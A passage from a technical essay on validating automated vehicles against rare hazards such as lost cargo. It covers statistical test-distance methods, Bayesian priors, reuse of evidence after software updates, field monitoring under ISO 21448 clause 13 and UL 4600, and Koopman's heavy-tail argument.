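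The method is more promising for the opposite error, false braking. Betschinske and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that first predicts a collision and then determines whether to brake. False predictions are much more frequent than false braking, so testers can estimate their rate quickly and multiply it by the probability that a false prediction leads to braking. This gives the rate of false braking. The vehicle's records contain each false prediction, but there may be no such intermediate event to count when perception overlooks an object such as a mattress.

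### Other ways to shorten the test

Birkemeyer and colleagues count 16 methods in ISO 21448 for evaluating residual risk. Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways of reducing the driving distance that testing requires, including some from outside the standard. They rated each on several criteria and stressed that the ratings are subjective. Continental, which has to pay for such test drives, funded the study.

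| Method | Protection against invalid results | Readiness for use |
|---|---|---|
| Split harm into exposure, control and severity | Neutral to good | Good |
| Split hazardous behavior into trigger and failure | Neutral to good | Neutral to good |
| Use redundant channels | Neutral | Good |
| Accept lower confidence | Poor | Good |
| Check results continuously (sequential testing) | Neutral | Good |
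| Use Bayesian priors | Poor to good | Poor to good |
| Drive unusually demanding routes | Poor | Poor |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Poor to good | Neutral |
| Replay old recordings | Neutral | Poor |
| Test selected scenarios | Neutral | Neutral |

They found that every method had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing.

Redundancy shortens the test because independent channels rarely fail together, so testers can check each one separately against a looser limit. The result is too optimistic if the same object makes several channels fail, as in the three-sensor example by Werling and colleagues. Statistical models can allow for this dependence, but someone has to estimate how strong it is.

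Sequential testing lets testers check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Its main benefit is that testers need not start over after an event. It shortens the minimum distance only if they accept a high chance of rejecting a vehicle that is good enough, more than about 92 percent at 99 percent confidence.

Near misses are far more common than collisions, so statisticians can fit a curve to near-miss data and extend it to estimate how often collisions occur. Betschinske and colleagues report studies in which such estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving. The method seems well suited to a vehicle that follows others too closely, because the gap can shrink gradually until they collide. It is less convincing for a mattress in the road that perception either detects at 90 meters or never detects, since a thousand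 comfortable stops for other objects provide little evidence about an object the vehicle doesn't slow down for.

A team that deliberately drives demanding routes meets dangerous situations more often than it would in normal driving, so it has to correct its risk estimates. The usual technique, importance sampling, weights each result by its probability in normal driving divided by its probability in the test. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which has mostly confined the technique to simple scenarios. If nobody has identified a trigger, the team cannot choose a route to make it more common, and has no probability from which to calculate the weight.

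Scenario-based testing has the same problem. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates risk by multiplying each scenario's frequency, crash probability and consequences, then summing the products over the whole ODD. An unlisted scenario adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. The number of tests is also a problem. In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) converted the required distance into an equivalent number of scenarios and found that it was about ten times what they considered feasible to simulate.

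Zhao and colleagues show that neither scenario testing nor road testing is always better, even at finding faults. To illustrate their argument, suppose a team divides its tests equally among 100 types of scenario, including debris in the lane and ordinary lane keeping. If debris accounts for 0.001 percent of situations in normal driving, the team tests it 1,000 times as often as road testing would, so scenario testing is much better at finding a fault that involves debris. But if lane keeping makes up 30 percent of normal driving, road testing gives 30 times as many chances to find a fault in it. And if the team leaves debris out of its 100 types, scenario testing may never reveal the debris fault, whereas road testing eventually will.

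### Estimating how much the test drives have not shown

A team can also use test drives to estimate how much it has yet to see. The Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to a type not yet seen. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the method to machine learning.

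Suppose reviewers go through recordings from 100 million kilometers of driving and log 1,000 solid objects lying in the lane. Most are pieces of tire, wood or metal, but 20 types appear only once, among them a mattress and a garden chair. The estimated probability that the next object will be of a new type is 20/1,000, or 2 percent. This is because, if we remove one of the 1,000 records at random, there is a 2 percent chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 999, and the chance should be about the same for a new record.

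Since the vehicle meets one object per 100,000 kilometers, it should meet a new type about once in 5 million kilometers, or 20 times in 100 million kilometers. If *A* is one collision over that distance, the vehicle can hit at most one new type in 20, assuming it never hits a familiar one. This gives the team a target for objects it cannot name, which a list of known objects could not provide.

The estimate depends on what counts as a type, which is difficult to decide. If the reviewers use eight broad categories, such as "wood" and "household goods", each will probably contain several objects, and the estimate falls to zero. If they also record color, size, road surface and light, nearly every record becomes unique and the estimate approaches 100 percent. Pal and colleagues observed the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 14 types of activity into 44 and then 78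 by adding sensor tilt and movement intensity, and each division increased the share of the data in types with few observations. They conclude that a coarse division gives only a lower bound.

Ideally, the vehicle would respond the same way to every object of a given type. With a neural network, the team does not know which objects to group together, since the vehicle may stop for a white mattress but fail to detect a gray one. The estimate also depends on how the reviewers find objects. If they work from the vehicle's own object list, they will not log a mattress that perception missed, and their estimate of the unseen share will be too low.

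*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) assumes that one can always find another type of scenario in the real world. Its method, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, gives the probability that a type with a certain frequency is still missing from the recordings. For example, a type that occurs once per 10 million kilometers has a probability of e⁻³, or 5 percent, of staying unseen for 30 million kilometers.

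If there are 1,000 such types, about 50 remain unseen, and the vehicle will meet one of those 50 every 200,000 kilometers on average. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknowns for high confidence may be too expensive. More driving may not help if the recording method is at fault. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, ask whether the scenarios collected from driving cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. Betschinske and colleagues caution that coverage may stay incomplete however much data a team collects.

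### Adding what the developer already believes

The Annex C formula does not use anything the team knew before the first test drive, but Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The team expresses its initial uncertainty about the event rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. Betschinske and colleagues trace the annex's formula to Littlewood and Wright, two specialists in software reliability, who used a flat prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. After an event-free test, this prior gives the same distances as before, but 95 percent is now the probability that the true rate lies below *A*, given that prior.

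The required distance depends on the prior. With Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, 192 million event-free kilometers are enough for 95 percent in the running example, instead of 300 million. The distance is shorter because Jeffreys' prior puts more weight on rates near zero, not because the vehicle is safer. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a better one.

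Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid choosing a complete prior. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "90 percent confidence that the rate is below the engineering goal". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result. When a test produces no events, this worst-case prior puts 90 percent of the probability exactly at the goal and the remaining 10 percent just above the claimed limit, where a vehicle that exceeds the limit is hardest to tell from one that meets it.

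One example uses deaths per mile. The claim is that the vehicle causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers, and the engineering goal is a hundred times stricter. Initial confidence of 90 percent that the vehicle meets the goal means odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 percent requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test drives must multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. After *n* miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of e^((*p* − ε)*n*), where *p* is the claimed limit and ε is the goal. Solving for *n* gives ln(2.11)/(*p* − ε), or about 69 million miles.

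The classical formula requires 275 million miles for the same claim, a figure made well known by a RAND Corporation study. A strong prior cuts that distance by three quarters, but starting with only 10 percent confidence raises it to 476 million miles, because the odds then have to grow 171-fold. The prior-based method is also very sensitive to failures. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, compared with about 5 billion by RAND's method.

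To justify the 90 percent, Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by conventional means. In the mattress example, this might be a detector that reacts to any solid obstacle regardless of its class. The statistical argument then depends on the kind of analysis it was supposed to replace, and an assessor who doubts that the detector would react to gray foam should not accept the 90 percent.

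*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, includes a defense of this approach by Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors. Strigini recalls an argument he and Littlewood published in 1993 about airliners, for which certifiers want an accident probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. They argued that the hours flown before certification add almost nothing to the certifiers' existing confidence. Strigini accepts that the conditions for the calculation are normally not met, but considers it useful for exposing claims that would be too optimistic even if those conditions were met.

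### When test drives differ from real use

The calculation assumes that the test fleet meets hazards as often as customers will. Test drivers may work mostly by day or near the company's offices. If they meet lost cargo half as often as customers do, 300 million kilometers count as only 150 million for that hazard, and the confidence falls from 95 to 78 percent. Reichenbächer and colleagues conclude that representative data has to come from customers' vehicles. Even then, new roads and roadworks keep changing the distribution, as Zhao and colleagues note.

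Events also have to be independent, but one truck may shed several mattresses, and a whole fleet may pass them in the same hour. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let an assessor state how strongly they suspect that successes come in runs. On a pessimistic reading, a long run of successes means the test conditions were all easy, in which case more successes under the same conditions add no new evidence.

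Even a small suspicion that test outcomes depend on one another can limit confidence. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the software is free of relevant faults but assigns a 5 percent probability to such dependence, the conservative result can approach 0.90/0.95, or 94.7 percent, but never reaches 95 percent. If the assessor believes only that failures are very rare, the result eventually declines as successes accumulate, because even a rare failure should have occurred by then, while perfectly correlated successes could continue forever. A few isolated failures can help by ruling out perfect correlation, though each one greatly lengthens the test. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to rule out the pessimistic explanations with other evidence before test driving begins. For lost cargo, a log of the objects the vehicle actually passed would be a good start.

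Testers must also recognize a hazardous event when it happens. If a safety driver brakes for the mattress, nobody observes whether the vehicle would have braked a moment later. The testers have to simulate this from the recording, and the simulation may be wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that count failures without distinguishing missed hazards from false alarms. It finds that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they try to use them cautiously.

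### Carrying evidence over to new software

The hundred test vehicles would need more than four years to complete the 95 percent test, and few developers leave their software unchanged for that long. With a new version every month, each version would get about 6 million kilometers of driving. If no event occurred in that distance, there would be roughly 6 percent confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million kilometers. Chambers, a systems engineer, takes the strict view that any edit to the software, even to a single network parameter, voids the evidence from earlier driving.

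The rule is this strict because a retrained network may handle pedestrians better but stop detecting gray foam, and no one can tell this from the changed parameters. Still, discarding all the old evidence after a trivial correction seems wasteful. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles in their example without a death, the further distance the new version must drive depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

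| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 percent, the new version surprisingly needs more driving than the old one did. This is because the assessor started with 90 percent confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. An assessor who can also justify 90 percent confidence that the new version meets the goal may do better to start the assessment afresh.

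"No worse" here refers to the overall rate of deaths, so a version that handles mattresses worse but pedestrians better can qualify. The 99 percent needs support, and ordinary regression tests, which check that old abilities still work, mainly cover situations the developer already knows. An unchanged safety subsystem would be better support because it limits the consequences of the network's errors, though a new network may make different errors from those the subsystem used to catch.

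Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticize the "all-or-nothing" treatment of old evidence and develop the method for a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, if the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario replaces less summer testing than the one before. They leave software changes for future work, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much a month of driving counts as evidence after an update.

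The most practical reply is to replay old recordings through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common industry practice and accept that it can make a new road test unnecessary if the replay is valid and only the software has changed. Changing or moving a sensor brings back the full requirement. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt are more skeptical, arguing that replaying recorded drives generally amounts to random testing and that a drive that challenged one system may be irrelevant to the next. For instance, the new software might have changed lanes well before the mattress, while the recording continues straight toward it.

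The recordings also lose value as evidence once developers learn from them. If a team retrains the network on the mattress the vehicle hit and then replays the same drive, success shows that the correction worked for that mattress. It is much weaker evidence that the vehicle can handle the other objects it would have met in the next 300 million kilometers. The team could keep some recordings away from the developers, but every failure it reports to them leaves fewer recordings they haven't learned from.

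A fleet in customers' hands could cover the distance quickly. In the exchange that Chambers reproduces, Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, objects to RAND's assumption of only 100 test cars. He imagines 100,000 vehicles, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year at 25 miles per hour. They would cover a billion kilometers a year and complete the 300 million in under four months. Strigini replies that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation at all. He points out that most types of large airliner were safe, as accident statistics show in retrospect, but a certifier has to decide whether a new type will be an exception.

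## The view that field monitoring can keep the safety argument valid

A certifier cannot know before release whether a new vehicle will be the exception, but can insist that the developer find out soon afterward. Supporters of field monitoring concede that neither analysis nor test driving can complete a safety argument. They want developers to notice unexpected events early, including harmless ones, and to fix the vehicle and the safety argument that did not account for them.

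Werling and colleagues give three reasons for monitoring BMW's Level 3 cars after release. The team may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, and conditions on the road may differ from its assumptions. The mix of scenarios may also shift over time, possibly because automated vehicles themselves change the traffic. Work done before release could not have measured this shift because it had not happened yet.

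Harmless surprises matter because developers can use them to find hazards before they cause harm. If a vehicle drives over a sheet of gray foam at full speed, its developer can learn that the perception system fails to detect low gray objects before one of its vehicles encounters a solid one.

### What clause 13 asks developers to watch

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the operation phase. Its main parts, according to ISO's table of contents, are "Topics for observation" and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that even a developer who has completed clauses 5 to 12 successfully may have to reconsider the risk if someone discovers a new hazard, functional insufficiency or triggering condition, or if an assumption about the environment or the traffic rules stops being true.

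At higher levels of automation, the vehicle may need an onboard recorder. Reichenbächer and colleagues list three kinds of scenario it can capture: an emergency maneuver by the system, an unexpected takeover by the driver, and a "minimal risk condition", such as a roadside stop when the vehicle cannot finish its trip.

Developers then feed any issue they find back into the earlier steps, as described in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on modeling errors in AI-based driving. For the mattress, engineers would repeat the steps from clause 7 through to a new release recommendation under clause 12. That could easily take months, so the developer also needs a measure it can take the same day.

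A BMW team analyzes every minimal risk maneuver in the customer fleet around the clock. If incidents cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, BMW immediately shuts the function down there, following predefined criteria. A local shutdown works for a hazard tied to a place, such as a noise barrier that causes radar errors, but not for lost cargo such as a mattress, which can turn up anywhere. Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within expected norms but give no figures. Because it drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, its record is weak evidence about the risk from mattresses at 108 km/h.

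Monitoring under Clause 13 can also check whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate, a use that Betschinske and colleagues mention. If the estimate is one collision with debris per 100 million kilometers and the fleet drives 200 million kilometers in its first year, the expected number of collisions is two. If the estimate is right, there is still about a one in seven chance of four or more collisions, but only a one in 60 chance of six or more, so six would be a good reason to reopen the safety argument. Two collisions would not prove the estimate right, because a fleet with twice the estimated rate would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

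### An argument for trusting the indicators

Under UL 4600, developers monitor their safety claims with safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with a threshold. Someone still has to explain why a given set of SPIs will give warning in time. Ratiu and colleagues found that the published material often leaves this reasoning implicit, so they wrote it out as a separate safety argument. Its main claim is that the developer uses SPIs in its safety management to keep a particular safety case valid throughout the vehicle's life.

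There are three supporting claims. The first is that the developer has defined enough indicators, both lagging ones that catch every incident, loss and near miss of the whole vehicle and leading ones that predict losses early enough for people to act. The second is that the developer collects violations reliably, analyzes them promptly and looks for the root cause of each. The third is that it responds adequately, by correcting the safety case and the indicators, by changing the software or training data, or by restricting operation, with restrictions ranging from a lower speed to grounding the fleet.

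Ratiu and colleagues then question their own argument with 11 "challenge claims". The most sweeping is that no set of safety performance indicators (SPIs) can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world. Others are that a safety case is too large for SPIs to cover every branch, that violations may leave too little time to respond, and that the restrictions may not prevent losses. Since nobody can settle these doubts in advance, the paper proposes eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the SPIs work as expected. The mattress examples here are invented.

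| What the meta-SPI detects | Example |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs although no lower-level SPI crossed its threshold | A vehicle hits a mattress while the rate of late detections is within its limit |
| An SPI for a higher-level claim fails without warning from lower-level ones | Near misses with debris exceed their limit, but every perception SPI is still true |
| New violations of an SPI arrive before the team has analyzed the old ones | Late detections pile up faster than engineers can review them |
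| The team finds no conclusive cause | Nobody can explain why the network overlooked the foam |
| Violations continue, and other data offer no insight | Late detections show no link to weather, road or software version |
| Violations continue after a response | The retrained network still detects debris late |
| Revised lower-level SPIs still predict nothing | A new SPI for low objects stays true while collisions continue |
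| Violations continue under restricted operation | Vehicles still hit debris at reduced speed |

These monitors would turn a vague worry about the indicators into a specific problem that a manager is responsible for. For instance, a backlog of unexamined violations calls for immediate contingency measures because the team can no longer keep up. But the meta-SPI most relevant to an overlooked mattress is triggered only after a loss. Ratiu and colleagues call their set of meta-SPIs incomplete and leave its validation to future work.

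### Estimating what is left from the rate of surprises

An indicator can warn only about a claim that someone has made. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (Koopman, 2020) adapts software reliability growth modeling to estimate how much the developers have not thought of. For more than 40 years, software engineers have used the falling number of bugs found per week to predict how many more they would find with further testing. Koopman applies the idea to surprises, such as an object nobody had realized belonged in the operational design domain (ODD).

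Each incident needs analysis before it can be counted as a surprise in Koopman's sense, which means that it reveals a missing requirement or something unknown in the environment. If the team had required the vehicle to detect low objects and a programmer's mistake made the software discard them, the incident is an ordinary design defect. Koopman also does not simply count disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control, because they have many different causes.

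In an illustrative pilot fleet, ten surprises occur, at 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.5, 3.6, 4.9, 6.4, 8.1 and 10 million kilometers. The intervals lengthen steadily from 0.1 to 1.9 million kilometers. The average is one surprise per million kilometers, but the trend suggests that the current rate is only about one per 2 million. The number of surprises *n* after *T* million kilometers follows a square-root curve:

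*n* = √(10*T*)

If the curve continues, the fleet will encounter √1100 − 10, or about 23, more surprises in the next 100 million kilometers. However, a curve with a ceiling fits nearly as well:

*n* = 11 × (1 − e^(−0.244*T*))

It comes within one surprise of the record at all ten points, yet it implies that there are only 11 surprises in total and the fleet has one left to find. The team cannot use the data to choose between 23 and one, because the choice depends on whether the number of surprises is limited, which is what the team wanted to know.

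The two curves are closer over short distances, predicting about 0.5 and 0.2 surprises in the next million kilometers. Koopman warns that every growth model comes with significant assumptions, and he draws only modest conclusions from the rate. He says a team that meets a surprise every hour should expect about the same rate soon after release. A team that has seen none in hundreds of thousands of hours can reasonably expect them to be infrequent, though he adds that this is still a gamble.

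Intervals between surprises can also lengthen even if safety hasn't improved, because reviewers get tired of investigating odd but harmless behavior or the vehicles keep driving the same familiar routes. Koopman's estimate holds only if people are really looking for surprises. He also wants evidence that the vehicle usually notices when something has gone wrong and responds safely. With 23 surprises in 100 million kilometers and a limit of one collision over that distance, no more than one surprise in 23 may end in a crash.

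### Releasing a vehicle on an expectation

Many developers aim for a "positive risk balance", usually meaning a lower death rate than comparable human-driven vehicles have. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Michael Wagner point out that only large-scale operation can supply enough data to be confident of that balance, but a developer would need that confidence to justify large-scale operation.

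The "positive trust balance" approach requires less confidence at release and more work afterward. It combines as much validation as is practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation, and a strong safety culture. Validation and engineering must give reason to expect that the risk will be acceptable, even though the uncertainty is still large. Feedback then reduces the uncertainty, and the safety culture is supposed to ensure that the company acts on what it learns.

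In an invented example, a developer is 90 percent confident that its vehicle has 0.2 collisions per 100 million kilometers, but sees a 10 percent chance that the true rate is 5. The expected rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68, which meets a limit of 1 even though there is a 10 percent chance that the true rate is five times the limit.

Near misses can reveal the dangerous vehicle quickly. If there are 20 near misses for every collision, the dangerous vehicle will average five in its first 5 million kilometers, and the good vehicle 0.2. A rule that stops the pilot at three near misses would stop the dangerous vehicle 88 percent of the time and the good one 0.1 percent of the time. Over that distance, the dangerous vehicle would cause an average of 0.25 collisions. Identifying it from crashes alone would take far longer, and Koopman and Wagner consider it unacceptable to let several fatal crashes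 accumulate before acting.

The proposal is weak because an essential piece of evidence at release is a promise about future conduct. Koopman and Wagner rule out the most obvious abuse, justifying low initial standards by saying that updates will fix the bugs. But it is harder for an assessor to judge whether a company will still fund its incident team in three years than to count test kilometers. Reporting duties would help. *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, from the British transport research organization TRL, proposes that manufacturers immediately tell the regulator of any event that invalidates the safety case, and periodically send other monitoring data so that the regulator can see trends.

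### Safety cases that change during operation

Most safety cases are documents that people revise from time to time. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews frameworks that instead strengthen or weaken individual claims as evidence arrives from operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes logging near misses and disengagements, and deriving new test scenarios from monitoring results. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes CERTAIN, an EU research project that is to develop a working method for continuous assessment by 2028.

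*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) also requires that the argument never be invalid after deployment. Yet under UL 4600, a violated SPI means that its claim has failed. Both can hold only if the SPIs attached to detailed claims trigger while the main claim is still true. For example, if the vehicle needs 90 meters to stop, a developer could set an SPI to trigger when the detection distance falls below 110 meters.

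In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) calculate how confidence in a claim should change. They express confidence as three numbers that add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). Their example network, which detects traffic cones at roadworks, found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand because the quality of the test data is in doubt.

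Under ordinary Bayesian updating, one more missed cone would lower the estimated detection rate from 95.62 to 95.58 percent, a change too small to notice. Herd and Heinemann therefore use an asymmetric rule in which periods without violations raise belief gradually, while a violation immediately moves belief to disbelief. They acknowledge that this gives up exact Bayesian results for faster reactions. The rule seems suitable for raising an alarm but less so for calculating residual risk, where a missed cone should change the estimate in proportion to the evidence it provides.

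Their monitor detects a violation by comparing the number of cones the network missed with the number actually present. This is possible because the cones are in a simulator, which supplies the true position of each one, information that a vehicle on a public road does not have.

### When perception never registered the mattress

If perception overlooks the mattress, the vehicle may drive on without logging anything. The recorder triggers that Reichenbächer and colleagues mention don't help much, because the system or a driver has to notice that something is wrong. In a Level 2 car, the recorder can save the scene as an unexpected takeover if the driver brakes, but a Level 4 vehicle has no driver watching the road.

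Common software monitors have the same limitation. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on vehicle architecture, finds that sanity checks, heartbeat checks and condition monitoring cannot detect errors about whether an object is present. A heartbeat check confirms that a component is still running. A sanity check looks for implausible values, but an empty lane is a plausible output even when the system has missed an object in it.

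Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, discuss a vehicle that might miss a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Engineers cannot measure the probability of a miss directly while the vehicle is driving, so they have to use substitutes. One is disagreement between several versions of a network, which they treat as a sign of doubt. Others are weather, time of day and vehicle speed, which all affect how well perception works. These are poor substitutes in the case of the mattress. If none of the networks has ever seen a mattress, they may all agree that the lane is empty, and the mattress may be lying there at noon in clear weather.

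Disagreement between sensors is more promising. In Werling and colleagues' example, the three-sensor vehicle ignores the mattress if only the radar detects it, but it could save the recording for later review. Many such recordings would show only a metal joint in the road. All the sensors may also miss the same object, a worse limitation that *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)* (2020) identifies as a particular concern.

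An accelerometer or contact sensor registers an object only if the vehicle hits it, so neither would register a mattress lying half a meter to the side of the vehicle's path. Even when the vehicle does hit something, thin foam may jolt it less than a pothole does. The developer could compare vehicles that pass the same spot. If they all register a jolt there for a week, the cause is probably a pothole, but if only one does, it may have hit an object.

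A program that reviews recordings offline can start from the frames in which the mattress is ten meters away and easy to recognize, then trace it backward to find when the vehicle should have detected it. But the program needs the recording, and Reichenbächer and colleagues list storage, wireless bandwidth and personal data protection as constraints on what production vehicles can collect. If vehicles upload only what a trigger has selected, they won't upload the recording of the overlooked mattress.

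Random uploads avoid that bias but catch few rare objects. At one mattress per 10 million kilometers, a fleet passes about ten in 100 million kilometers, and a random one percent sample has about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. The same sample would include about ten of the 1,000 solid objects of all kinds that the fleet encountered. Ten objects are enough to reveal a detector that misses half of them, but too few to reveal a detector that misses one in a hundred.

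Reports from outside the vehicle are crude, but they don't depend on any onboard system. If a road crew removes a mattress at a known time and place, the developer can check which of its vehicles had just passed and examine their recordings. This requires vehicles to keep ordinary recordings for a few days, and someone to arrange the exchange with road operators and the police. Such an arrangement would probably find more silent misses per euro than another onboard monitor.

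### Who bears the risk while the fleet learns

Critics object that other road users bear the risk while the developer learns. Koopman and Wagner reply that a developer can learn from near misses before anyone is hurt, and can start with a small pilot fleet once it expects that fleet to be safe enough. During supervised driving, a safety driver can also brake for whatever the vehicle overlooks.

The near-miss reply works for a vehicle that brakes late, but much less well for one that never detects the object, because that vehicle records a near miss only if one of the other sources reveals it. Supervised driving works for mattresses, though slowly. The hundred test vehicles from the statistical example cover 70 million kilometers a year and would meet about seven mattresses a year. They would take 14 years on average to meet an object that turns up once per billion kilometers.

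A larger fleet finds hazards sooner but exposes more people to them before a repair is ready. At a billion kilometers a year, a fleet encounters about two mattresses a week. If the team needs eight weeks to correct the software after the first collision, the vehicles will encounter about 15 more in the meantime. Driving more slowly would make those collisions less severe, but only grounding the fleet would prevent them all. A company is unlikely to ground its fleet after one mattress collision unless it has written the criteria in advance, as BMW did for its area shutdowns.

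A repair also prevents only events that would otherwise have happened again. If there were 1,000 kinds of unknown hazard, each occurring once per 10 billion kilometers, the same fleet would encounter about 100 of these events in a year, involving some 95 kinds. Fixing each of those kinds separately and perfectly would reduce the rate of such events by less than 10 percent. The reduction can be much larger if each repair also covers objects that no vehicle has met yet. Adding a "mattress" label to the network would barely change the rate, whereas a detector for anything low and solid might reduce it substantially.

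## The view that new objects never run out and vehicles must cope without recognizing them

Philip Koopman has argued since 2018 that vehicles will need to notice when they face something new and stay safe anyway, because developers may never run out of new hazards to fix. In a blog post that year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he doubted that, if the risk has a heavy tail, developers would ever reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for a failure and fixing it.

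### Two roads with the same rate of surprises

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. In one there are 100 kinds of surprise, and a billion miles of testing reveals each about ten times. In the other there are 100,000 kinds, and the same billion miles reveals 1 percent of them. Fixing that 1 percent raises the average from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

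The arithmetic is easier to follow with smaller, invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 types of hazard and a fleet meets each once per million miles. Alternatively, suppose there are 100,000 types and the fleet meets each once per 100 million miles. Both fleets start with one surprise per thousand miles. Assume that encounters are independent and that the developers permanently fix each type when they first meet it. A type with a rate of *r* per mile is still unseen after *T* miles with probability e^(−*rT*), so *N* types leave a surprise rate of

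*N* × *r* × e^(−*rT*)

After 10 million miles, *rT* is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the first rate has fallen by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the second by about 10 percent.

| Miles driven | 1,000 types: fixed so far | Miles per surprise | 100,000 types: fixed so far | Miles per surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 632 | 2,700 | 995 | 1,010 |
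| 10 million | 1,000 | 22 million | 9,516 | 1,105 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | No types left | 63,212 | 2,700 |

A real road probably has hazards of both sorts. If each sort causes half of the surprises at the start, the distance between surprises nearly doubles to 1,960 miles in the first 3 million miles, then rises only to 2,210 by 10 million. A team that extrapolated from its first year would greatly overestimate later improvement.

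The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every fix works. Koopman returned to the argument in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) and added that retraining a network on a hazard sometimes fails to correct its behavior. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one network does everything from sensor data to driving commands, makes faulty behavior harder to remove. Liu and Feng offer a more general reason why rare events are hard to learn. A network adjusts its parameters in a direction averaged over many training examples. If only one example in a million contains information about the hazard, the rest add noise. Under their assumptions, the variance of that average is at least a million times what it would be without the uninformative examples.

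Koopman also widens the definition of an edge case to anything that the training data lacks or under-represents, however common it is in the world. Winter parkas are an edge case for a network trained in summer. New combinations of ordinary things also count. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a road worker holding up a stop sign, but the vehicle may drive on after stopping for the pedestrian and must wait for the worker. Koopman considers the supply of such cases practically infinite, so he asks whether developers can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable. He guesses that this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

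### Which case the road resembles

Nobody has shown that the objects on real roads follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman's 2018 slide on the heavy tail has a question mark in its title, and Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that the much-discussed "long tail" had not been rigorously defined or had its properties analyzed. Abrecht and colleagues warn developers not to neglect heavy tails but do not measure one.

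*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a measurement. It finds that a shifted power law describes the random variation in both human and automated driving, especially in the rare extremes. Under a power law, extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. This makes a heavy tail of objects more plausible, but the study measured driving behavior, not how many kinds of object end up on the road.

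People in the industry mostly agree with Koopman. Ed Olson, chief executive of the robotaxi company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that collecting edge cases works badly because vehicles keep encountering new ones. The same article reports that the robotaxi company Motional finds less than 1 percent of its driving data helpful. That low percentage would be unsurprising whether there were 1,000 hazards or 100,000, since most driving is uneventful either way.

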